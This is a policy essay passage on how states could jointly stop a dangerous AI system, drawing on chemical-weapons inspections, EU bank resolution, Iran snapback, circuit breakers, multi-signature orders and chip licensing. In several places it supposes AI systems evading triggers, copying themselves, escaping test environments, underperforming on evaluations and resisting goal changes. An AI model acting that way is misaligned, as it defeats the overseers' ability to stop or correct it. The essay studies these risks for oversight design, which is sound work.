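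The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The inspection therefore goes ahead if eleven members do nothing.

Several provisions discourage abuse. The accuser must supply the information behind its suspicion. After the inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, considers making it pay some of the costs. The host may protect confidential information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. A similar provision for model weights might make AI inspections easier for China to accept.

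The inspectors may still have to wait at the site. The Convention's Verification Annex lets the host negotiate the boundaries of the inspection and keep the team out for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country. With the 12 hours' notice, the host could have five days to move or destroy evidence. A company could delete an AI system's logs in much less time.

By 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, no state had requested a challenge inspection, despite serious accusations. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia but asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons only to help identify the poison. In Syria, the organisation's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission with the government's consent. In 2021, 45 countries questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny under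 a milder procedure that gives a government ten days to answer, and Russia responded with its own questions.

The 12-hour rule removed the Council as an obstacle, but governments still have several reasons not to request an inspection. If inspectors found nothing, they would seem to clear the suspect. The request might also reveal an intelligence source or provoke a demand for an inspection in return. Each year without a request makes the first one look more hostile. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but that effect can't be measured because nobody has used the procedure.

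### Banco Popular's last night

The European Union uses a similar rule to deal with failing banks. The original 2014 text (on EUR-Lex) gives the leading role to the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency. Usually the European Central Bank (ECB) first finds that a bank is failing or likely to fail. If no private rescue is likely and the public interest requires action, the Board adopts a "resolution scheme", which can wipe out shareholders or sell the bank.

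The European Commission, the EU's executive, then has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to the parts that involve policy choices. In the first 12 hours it can also propose that the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, object on the ground that the scheme is not in the public interest. The Council of the EU (2016) adopted a special decision on how to handle these proposals. The Council acts by simple majority, so no government has a veto, and it lets the scheme through if it does not act within the 24 hours.

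Anyone who objects must give reasons. If the Commission objects to a policy choice, the Board has eight hours to revise the scheme. If the Council finds no public interest in resolution, the bank goes through ordinary insolvency under national law. Blocking the scheme therefore does not let a failing bank carry on as before.

The Board first used the procedure on Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest bank, which had made heavy losses on property loans. On Saturday 3 June 2017, as depositors withdrew their money, the Board asked Spain's resolution authority to look for buyers. On Monday the bank began drawing emergency loans from the Spanish central bank. By Tuesday it had borrowed about €3.5 billion and run out of acceptable collateral.

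That day the bank's directors told the ECB that it was likely to fail, and the ECB agreed. Two banks, BBVA and Santander, had signed confidentiality agreements to examine the accounts. BBVA decided not to bid, and Santander offered one euro at 3.12 on Wednesday morning. The Board adopted the scheme and sent it to the Commission shortly after five o'clock, and the Commission endorsed it at about half past six. Santander took over the bank, whose branches opened as usual that morning. About 300,000 shareholders lost their whole investment, as did the holders of some €2 billion of bonds.

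The Commission used less than an hour and a half of its 24 hours, and the Council never had to vote. But Banco Popular was a favourable case, because the bank admitted that it was failing, the national authority was ready to carry out the sale, and the Board had started looking for a buyer three days earlier. The host in the payments case, by contrast, believes its company's assurance that the engineers can contain the problem.

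Investors brought more than a hundred cases before the EU's courts. The General Court rejected the first test cases in June 2022. In June 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a scheme takes legal effect through the Commission's endorsement, so investors should have sued the Commission, not the Board. The procedure is therefore a hybrid, in which the Council can let a scheme pass by staying silent but the Commission must endorse it. The Court of Justice rejected further appeals in October 2024. The sale stood throughout the seven years of litigation.

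The 24-hour window can also make the procedure look faster than it is. Under the original rules, if a rescue needed state aid or money from the EU's resolution fund, the Board could not adopt a scheme until the Commission had cleared the aid. Banco Popular's rescue needed neither. A 2026 reform by the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament lets the Board adopt the scheme first, but the aid still needs the Commission's approval. An AI treaty with a short deadline for objections could have a similar hidden delay, for example if the host's courts first had to approve access to the company's logs.

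### The return of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the UN's sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) gave them one, known as "snapback".

Any state in the deal could start the procedure by notifying the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt a resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by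 vetoing continued relief, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains.

The same resolution reversed a second default, this one in Iran's favour. When the committee overseeing the deal recommended a nuclear-related sale to Iran, the sale was approved unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. A permanent member could therefore protect the sale by vetoing that resolution.

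The United States tried to start snapback on 20 August 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn from the deal. In *The United States has an explicit right to initiate snapback*, its ambassador, Craft (2020), argued that the text of the resolution still listed the United States as a participant. According to a memo published by Just Security (2020), nearly every other Council member rejected this claim, arguing that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant. This dispute over who could start the procedure was enough to defeat it. The Council's presidents declined to put a resolution to the vote, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored.

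France, Germany and Britain (the E3) were still in the deal when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They had offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September, but the E3 did not think it went far enough.

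On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the relief. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month extension, with the same result (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025).

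Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so no permanent member had to use its veto to restore the sanctions. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because if the nine opponents of relief had proposed new sanctions in the ordinary way, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution.

### Two readings of one resolution

China, Iran and Russia maintain that the sanctions never returned. The Secretary-General's December report, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231* (United Nations, 2025), sets out both sides' letters. Iran and Russia argued that the E3 could not use the procedure because they had broken the deal themselves. In October 2023 the E3 had kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift, citing Iran's own violations. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that a party that does not fulfil its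 obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them.

The second objection is that the deal required its members to work through its dispute procedure before going to the Council. The E3 had started that procedure on 14 January 2020. A timeline by Iran Watch shows that the discussion period was extended on 23 January, and then indefinitely on 4 February. Russia said the participants had never agreed that the procedure was under way, and Iran said it had not been exhausted.

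The E3 replied that Resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance, and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed the start of the dispute procedure in 2020. The IAEA had found Iran enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and holding nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile. Iran denied violating the deal, while China blamed the American withdrawal for Iran's reduced compliance.

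The E3 have the stronger case on the wording of the resolution, which only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure and does not make the right to notify depend on doing so. The argument that the E3 had forfeited their rights is harder to dismiss, because the resolution does not specify whether a participant in breach can start snapback. It also names no court or other body to decide the question.

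The resolution's expiry date made the disagreement worse. All its provisions were to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, unless snapback had already taken place. If the E3's notification was valid, the sanctions had returned and the expiry clause no longer applied, but if it was void, the whole resolution had lapsed and Iran was permanently free of UN sanctions. Each side could therefore claim that its preferred outcome had taken effect automatically, and each had permanent members that could veto any Council decision to the contrary.

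### Restored sanctions without a working committee

The UN's staff notified member states that the old resolutions applied again. Iran's Foreign Ministry argues that the staff had no authority to do this, because only the Council can interpret its own decisions. Many governments accepted the result anyway. The EU reimposed its own sanctions within two days. In June 2026, France, Britain, the United States and five other countries called on every UN member to apply the UN measures, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

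Russia apparently does not apply the restored resolutions. An editorial by VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports the US government's claim that Russia supplied attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026, in breach of one of them. Russia does not consider itself bound by that resolution.

The old sanctions resolutions also relied on an oversight committee, the 1737 Committee, and the dispute over its chair held up all the Council's other committee appointments in 2026. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Colombia proposed that the 1737 Committee appoint its own chair at a separate meeting, so that the Council could publish the other appointments without mentioning it. The Western members gave up their demand for a single package, but China and Russia were uneasy about holding any meeting of a committee they believed no longer existed.

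The damage spread to matters unrelated to Iran. A working group on children in armed conflict had a backlog of seven country reports. The Council's monthly presidents took over only the chairs' most urgent duties, and some members feared that doing more would reduce the pressure for a deal. When China held the presidency in May, it chose not to circulate the 1737 Committee's report, and Colombia circulated it the following month.

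On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for violating its nuclear obligations. The next day, Russia and China again opposed a push to revive the UN Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later, they vetoed the renewal of the committee's panel of experts, despite 11 votes in favour. The United States said it would concentrate on appointing a chair and updating the list of sanctions targets (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). By 1 October, it was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

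Snapback had thus overcome the deadlock only on the sanctions. Renewing the experts' mandate still required an ordinary resolution, which China and Russia could veto, and appointing a chair required everyone's agreement. The restored sanctions also did not bring Iran back into compliance. In September 2026 Britain accused Iran of speeding up enrichment while keeping inspectors out. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026, so snapback can explain only part of Iran's refusal.

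### What an AI stop order could borrow

| | Challenge inspection | EU bank resolution | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start | Any member state | Single Resolution Board | Any state in the nuclear deal |
| Time to object | 12 hours | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Needed to block | 31 of 41 Council members | The Commission, or a majority of ministers if the Commission proposes it | A resolution with nine votes and no veto |
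| Use | None by 2025 | Banco Popular in 2017, and two subsidiaries of Russia's Sberbank in 2022 | Failed attempt in 2020, completed in 2025 |
| Acceptance | Untested | Authorities complied at once; investors sued | Many states complied; Iran, China and Russia did not |

The bank procedure was the fastest in practice and won the most cooperation. This is probably less because of its rule on objections than because EU countries had already accepted common laws, a common supervisor and courts whose rulings they obey. The states in an AI agreement might share none of these. The Iran case is the better guide to a treaty between rivals, except that governments willing to apply sanctions could do so without Russia, whereas a stop order needs the cooperation of the country hosting the AI system.

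None of the three deadlines would fit into the eight hours available in the payments case. The solution could be to stop the system first and let members object afterwards. The EU has to hear objections before a bank is sold because a sale is very hard to undo, but a company can switch an AI system back on. The neighbour's request could stop the system immediately for one day, during which a majority of the other governments could lift the stop. A second stop on the same evidence should need a vote in favour, because otherwise the neighbour could keep the system off for months by repeating its request every day.

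The 2020 dispute shows that the treaty would have to define precisely who may ask for a stop. It should state whether a government keeps that right after leaving the agreement or while breaking it, and whether it must try other procedures first. The treaty should also name someone who can certify within minutes that a request is valid, and a court to hear complaints while the system stays off. Otherwise the host could declare the request void and ignore it, as Iran did.

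Charging for false alarms would deter some frivolous requests, but not the most worrying ones. At the earlier prices of £500 million for a missed danger and £10 million for a needless one-day stop, a neighbour that had to pay for false alarms would still gain by requesting a stop whenever it thought the chance of danger was above about 2 per cent. A rival government whose own AI company stood to earn £30 million from the interruption could pay the charge and still profit. Requiring two of the five assessors to support the request would screen out bad requests more effectively.

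The penalties should also apply only to bad faith, and a common fund should cover the cost of honest mistakes. States have been too reluctant to use challenge inspections, and a neighbour that feared a large bill might wait for better evidence until the system had copied itself.

The EU's fallback is also worth copying. If members lifted a stop, the system could restart with its outside network connections still cut until engineers had finished their review. An objecting government would then choose between two forms of control, and the host might accept the initial stop more readily.

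The treaty would also have to cover everything needed to carry out the stop. If the inspectors' mandate, their budget or the appointment of their chief required a new vote, a host that had failed to block the order could block those instead. States could approve all three when they signed the treaty and let them continue unless a majority voted to end them. The host could still turn the inspectors away at the data centre, but it would have to do so openly and could no longer claim that nobody had the authority to send them.

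## Automatic triggers and orders signed by several states

When automated systems set off harmful reactions in one another, the emergency may be over before any government can object, so states that want a say in how it ends have to decide beforehand. They can agree on a trigger, a condition that automatically starts a measure as soon as instruments detect that condition. For slower emergencies, in which someone has to weigh the evidence, they can agree how many states must sign an order before an AI system or its hardware carries it out.

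### The parts of a trigger

For an automatic trigger, negotiators have to specify what the instruments measure, who runs them, where the threshold lies, what happens when a reading crosses it, and how normal operation resumes. American stock exchanges have had one since 1988 and have changed most of its parts.

The exchanges measure how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the halts are for falls so severe that they may exhaust the market's liquidity, leaving sellers unable to find buyers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the present thresholds in 2012, and Bookmap's *Trading Circuit Breakers and Halts* lists them as still in force in 2026.

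| Fall since the previous close | Between 9.30 a.m. and 3.25 p.m. | After 3.25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Trading resumes without a vote when the fifteen minutes are up, and each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day.

The exchanges originally set the thresholds in points of the Dow Jones index, which stood at about 2,100 in 1988. A fall of 350 points would have been about 17 per cent then, but it was only 4.5 per cent on 27 October 1997, when it triggered the first halt. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reported that the index had more than quadrupled by the time regulators switched to percentages. An AI treaty that fixed its threshold as an amount of computing power would have a similar problem. As chips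 got cheaper, ordinary training runs would start to exceed the threshold, while more efficient methods would let some dangerous runs stay below it.

The new percentages turned out to be too high. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, but the market-wide halt never operated because its lowest threshold was 10 per cent. Regulators responded by introducing halts for any selected share that moved 10 per cent in five minutes (WatersTechnology, *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp*). They later added price bands that block trades too far from recent prices, and cut the market-wide thresholds to their present levels (WatersTechnology, *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*). Markets Media reported that even after these changes the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, was asking how one set of halts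 could suit the whole range of shocks in modern markets.

### Do halts calm a market?

Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped by it, so prices could fall faster as they near the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. It may have been severe in China, which introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016, with thresholds at 5 and 7 per cent. Prices crossed both that day. On 7 January they crossed both within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. When trading resumed after the 30-minute American halt of 1997, prices fell again until they reached the second trigger, a total decline of 7 per cent, according to the SEC.

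Other halts seem to have helped. During the 2010 crash, a futures exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in one widely used contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7 per cent halt operated on four days, and the fall in prices did not reach 13 per cent on any of them. A working group from the securities industry concluded that these halts had calmed trading without doing harm, though the exchanges in the group were judging their own rule. It is also impossible to know how prices would have moved without the halts. China's thresholds were unusually close together, which left little room for prices to settle after the first pause, so the evidence mildly favours halts with widely spaced thresholds.

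An AI company could also avoid setting off a trigger, for example by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones. An AI system working against its operators might stay just below the threshold or copy itself before reaching it. States could publish the rule and the penalties but keep secret which connections the instruments check and when.

### What an AI trigger could measure

Instruments can detect some AI events as clearly as a fall in share prices, but many other events need interpretation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes security devices for AI chips that could check many claims automatically, and discusses the last two difficulties in this table.

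| Event | What instruments can record | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a closed test environment | A connection to an unapproved address | Very little, if the environment should have no outside access |
| A system copies itself | A transfer as large as the model's weights | Whether this is a routine backup |
| A training run exceeds an agreed size | Computing power used | Whether the resulting model is dangerous |
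| A model gains a dangerous ability | Test scores | Whether someone trained it to underperform |
| An agent looks for flaws in software | The search | Whether the user will repair the flaws or exploit them |

A trigger could have caught the unauthorised connections in the tests of summer 2026. The payments case is harder if the company sells the system as an agent that uses the internet all day. The system's attack on the neighbour's banks might then look like ordinary traffic, so someone would have to examine the evidence.

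False alarms also add up when instruments check continuously. If a treaty covers 1,000 data centres and the trigger misfires at each of them once in ten years, it will stop one of them without cause about every four days. The automatic measure therefore has to be one that does little damage, such as cutting outside connections for an hour. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns because of the damage a false alarm would do, but allows a possible exception, with extreme thresholds, for cases where people can no longer carry out containment themselves.

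Gruetzemacher adds two design rules. If the circuit breaker fails or someone tampers with it, the AI system should end up disconnected. After a halt, systems should restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay in it until engineers confirm that the threat is gone. The second rule differs from the practice of stock exchanges, which resume normal trading after fifteen minutes. The difference is justified because a pause gives traders time to think but does not repair a faulty AI system.

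### Orders that need several signatures

When a decision requires human judgment, states can still agree on the procedure in advance. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. A data centre's control system could store the public keys of five states and accept a stop order only if at least two of those states had signed it. Cryptographers call this a 2-of-5 rule, and the general form k-of-n.

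Another method splits a single key into shares. Under a 2-of-5 rule, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each state gets a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one state learns nothing about the key, but any two states can draw the line and find it. Larger quorums use curves that take more points to determine. Separate signatures suit a treaty better, because everyone can see which governments gave the order and hold them to account.

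The order must also name the system, the action and the period it covers. It needs a fresh random number, or someone could save a valid restart order and use it again after the next stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses such numbers to prevent chip licences from being reused. A signature proves only that someone used the key. That person may have stolen it, or the government that signed the order may have weak evidence.

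### Two to stop, four to restart, five to change objectives

If a fifth state joined the four in the payments case, they could require two signatures to stop a system, four to restart it and all five to change its objectives.

| Order | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it | Keys a thief would need | Keys the states could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Restart | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
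| Change objectives | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The neighbour would sign a stop order at once, so the order would need only one more signature, from any of the other four governments. By the earlier waiting-time estimate, the chance of getting that signature within eight hours would be 74 per cent. A restart can usually wait longer, since the main cost of delay is lost business.

The argument for these numbers is that governments can lift a stop the next morning but may not be able to reverse a change of objectives. Most goals give a system some reason to avoid further updates, so a powerful system with a new goal might resist getting the old one back. A new goal could also favour some states over others for as long as the system ran. This argument is weaker for the models of 2026, because their developers routinely retrain them and can keep copies of earlier versions. The five-signature rule should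 therefore cover only changes that the states themselves impose and any change to the list of key-holders. Restoring a permission is riskier than removing one, so removal can require two signatures and restoration four.

Requiring all five signatures gives every state a veto, which it can use to hold out for concessions. But a state that holds out cannot keep a faulty system running, because any two of the others can stop it. A lost key is a bigger problem. If four states could replace the fifth's key whenever they liked, they could also forge its consent. Each state should therefore keep encrypted backups of its key in several places, as Petrie advises for chip-licensing keys, and the treaty should make the other states wait some months before they can replace a key.

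Stopping a system can cause harm that lifting the stop does not undo, for example if the system is running a hospital's equipment or defending a bank against hackers. OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to prepare for sudden shutdowns before taking irreversible steps, for instance by backing up their work and recording how to undo it. A treaty could ask operators of essential systems to register a fallback, such as manual control. Two signatures would then start a handover to the fallback, and three would be needed to cut the system off before the handover was complete.

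Two states might also stop a rival's system for commercial or military advantage. Five states form ten pairs, six of which exclude the host. The host could retaliate with one ally's help, which might deter abuse or end with every country's systems switched off. Requiring the backing of two of the five assessors, as before, would protect the host better.

The most serious objection is that two states could turn a temporary stop into a permanent ban. After they have signed the stop, only three states remain, one fewer than a restart needs. Lowering the restart quorum to three would not solve this, because the same two could stop the system again a minute later. If *s* states can stop a system and *r* can restart it, out of *n*, then those who stopped it can block a restart whenever

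*s + r > n*

and if the sum is no larger than *n*, the two sides can overrule each other for ever. The way out is to change the numbers over time. Two states could stop a system for one day, during which a restart would need four signatures. After that it could run in safe mode, cut off from outside networks, and any three states could restore normal operation. A second stop on the same evidence would also need three. Since 3 + 3 is more than 5, the two sides could not keep overruling each other, and a minority of two could no longer impose a lasting ban. A majority still could, but it would have to do so openly.

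### What the system must be told

If the order goes to the AI system itself, the system has to recognise it. Developers' published rules do not yet provide for orders from several states. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, from "root" rules that nobody can override, through OpenAI's own instructions, to those of business customers and then ordinary users. Governments have no rank of their own, so a stop order would have to go through the company. A later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, but if two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. These rules date from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not mention the ranking among the changes listed for August 2026.

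Anthropic gives its official decision-making processes the final say on safety matters involving its model, Claude, and notes that government regulation can influence those processes. It tells Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to shut it down or retrain it, though Claude may openly disagree. If someone steals the model's weights, or a group inside the company bypasses the official processes, Claude no longer has to support their attempts to control it. This is a sensible protection against theft, but under a treaty, Claude might treat foreign inspectors as illegitimate if they took over the data centre after the company defied a valid order. To prevent this, the rules would have to name the multinational authority and explain how to check its signatures before any dispute arose.

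They would also have to deal with disagreement among the members. Harms, who developed the idea of corrigibility as a singular target, lists as an open question whether a team of people can be a principal. *A structural similarity between two open corrigibility questions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows why the usual rule of following the latest order fails for a group. Suppose five people vote in turn on what an agent should do, four for action A and the last for action B. An agent that treats each vote as a new order will do B, although it would have done A if the same people had voted in the reverse sequence. The essay suggests treating all the votes within an agreed period as one decision.

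For signed orders, the system could apply the latest-order rule to each state separately, so that a state's new signature cancels its old one, and then count the signatures that remain. If each state could support only one order at a time, a two-signature stop and a four-signature restart could never both be valid, because together they would need six states.

Harms has sketched how a corrigible agent might serve two principals who disagree. If one orders a large project and the other forbids it, the agent doesn't carry it out, because that has less impact. If one tells it to stop obeying the other, it refuses unless both agree. If one orders it to shut down so that he can alter it alone, it warns the other and then shuts down. Such an agent would be easy to stop but hard for one principal to take over, which is also the aim of the different quorums. These are only illustrations, and Harms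 noted in an October 2025 interview with Wilbin that essentially no benchmarks or training runs had followed. Nobody has shown that a trained model would handle disagreements among five governments this way.

The system also needs instructions for when the authority is silent or split. If the authority is split, the system should keep to the last valid order and gain no new permissions. For example, if three states want to restart a stopped system and four must agree, it stays off. Silence is harder to handle because it may mean that the governments are content or that an attacker has cut their communications. OpenAI's rules for long tasks require the model to pass any stop request on to other agents it has put to work, and to stop when a timer runs out until someone confirms what it may do next. Such a timer is safe when the authority has been disabled, but it also lets anyone who can block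 the messages shut the system down. Essential systems would need longer timers than experimental ones.

### Chips that several states could govern

Such instructions work only if the system follows them. Several proposals from 2025 would build the states' control into the chips, where the AI system's cooperation matters less. Petrie's design adds thousands of small security circuits to each chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises with each valid licence and falls with each operation. At zero, the circuit stops doing an essential job, such as routing data, and the chip fails. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable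 most of them without damaging the rest of the chip.

Several parties could hold the licensing keys jointly. If renewing a licence took signatures from four of five states, any two could stop the chip by withholding theirs, so the same rule would require two states to stop a chip and four to restart it. But the stop would take effect only when the current licence ran out. With daily licences, a decision made at a random moment would have only a one-in-three chance of taking effect within eight hours. Hourly licences would be faster, but a short network failure could then shut down every chip, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days. These chips are therefore better suited to stopping a dangerous training run than to the payments case. Stopping a chip would also stop everything running on it, and would have no effect on copies that had reached ordinary chips.

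*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar "pause button", a licence for a fixed amount of computation, and warns that unauthorised parties might forge licences. Petrie and colleagues propose a more flexible system that would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. This processor would check what the chip is doing and, if the chip's owners or governments wish, enforce rules. Several important states, or a large majority of all members, would have to sign any change to the rules. A chip that missed a regular update, perhaps every three months, would stop working. The rules could also require several states to approve each large training run.

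Nobody has yet put working chips under the joint control of several states. Petrie's paper presents a design and analyzes possible attacks, and Petrie and colleagues expect that adequate physical security and verification could take several years. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a hardware expert recalls that security researchers had broken every hardware security module, a component built to protect secret keys, that they had obtained. Better protection may mean delaying or redesigning the whole AI chip, which manufacturers have little commercial reason to do. Separate devices that monitor the chips from outside would avoid this conflict with manufacturers' commercial interests.

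Politics could delay these chips as much as engineering could. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to many national ones, and that governments already restricting chip exports would gain a more precise tool. It proposes subsidised trials in public services where they would be politically easiest, such as national health systems. These trials would test the technology but leave out the companies whose systems matter most. Petrie and colleagues also concede that worldwide control over computing power could invite serious abuse, and that any state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without the controls.

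## One emergency under four proposed arrangements

Until several states can govern chips jointly, they can stop an AI system in another country only through institutions that have been proposed but don't yet exist. The following example shows how these institutions would differ. At hour 0, engineers in states B and C trace attacks on their networks to an AI system that a company runs in state A. A's government doubts the evidence. As in the payments case, the governments have eight hours to agree on a stop.

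We assume that each arrangement is fully working and that all three states belong to it. State A could be the United States, China or a smaller country with one large data centre, and the outcome often depends on which it is.

### The developer or the host acts alone

The developer could stop the system at once, because nobody else has to agree. In the incidents of summer 2026, the organisations running the tests stopped them between an hour and about a day after noticing the trouble. Companies also sometimes hold back voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay disclosed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the company in A has a valuable product to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting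 the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

A's government could compel the company to stop. A host government can act abruptly, as the United States did with its order of 12 June 2026. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees, so the company said it would have to disable both models for every customer. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) linked the ban to cybersecurity concerns. According to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026),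 the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June after a national security review. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Customers had lost the models for nearly three weeks, and no other country had a vote in the decision.

The order would not have suited the incident in A very well. It restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. A ban on foreign users could have let tests like OpenAI's continue as long as the testers were American. One government's review also gives other governments little assurance. Less than four weeks after the ban ended, Mythos 5 accounted for most of the misbehaviour in tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had switched off some safeguards, though, so the American reviewers may have been judging a safer version.

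Other governments would also find it hard to check how the United States had used its powers. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised a separate executive order on AI, issued shortly before the ban, for relying on broad discretion and trying to avoid ordinary rulemaking and judicial scrutiny. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If A barred such sharing, engineers in B might be unable to examine the system attacking them.

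Clearer legislation could help with some of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of these measures concern models still in development, so they would add little to A's power over a system already in use. But if the evaluators had access to the company's logs, A's ministers could ask them about the evidence at hour 0 instead of relying on the company's assurances.

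The main argument for letting the host act first and seek international approval afterwards is speed. A's police can reach the data centre, its regulators know the operator, and its government doesn't need foreign consent. Other states could then review the stop and decide whether it should continue. In June 1950 the Security Council similarly endorsed help for South Korea that the United States had already announced. The review would also give a hearing to people who had no say in the first decision, such as the foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models.

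But the host may be at fault. A's ministers may be protecting the company, or the system may belong to A's own intelligence service. A review can confirm or lift a stop that A has ordered, but it cannot order one if A refuses. B and C could then cut their network links to A, ban the company's products and perhaps seize its assets on their own territory, but the system would keep running.

### A council of the United States and China

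*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, defined there as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

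An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work, and each Council member could veto its decisions. If A were one of those members, it could therefore block almost anything. If A were a smaller country, it would have no veto but would still benefit from any disagreement between the Council's members.

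The treaty would partly resolve A's doubts about the evidence. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous verification, so inspectors might already be inside the data centre at hour 0. But their main job would be to distinguish training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how hard it would be to monitor what a finished model is doing.

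If the company were still training the system, the technical body could order it to pause as soon as monitoring showed worrying behaviour. The draft limits this power to training runs and contains no similar power over systems in ordinary use, because controls on use would be more invasive and, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. The break-ins of 2026 have since shown that agents in use can do serious damage without that ability.

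Another article might fill the gap by requiring the owner to power off chips if the technical body cannot be sure they are free of prohibited activities, mainly large training runs. Officials could argue that a company that has lost control of a system cannot vouch for what its chips are doing. A could reply that the treaty does not prohibit hacking, and that the inspectors can see that nobody is training anything.

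The treaty also makes it harder to start a training run than to continue one. A run above the monitoring threshold needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so either country can block it. Once the run has started, either country can veto an order to pause it.

### The Director-General's thirty days

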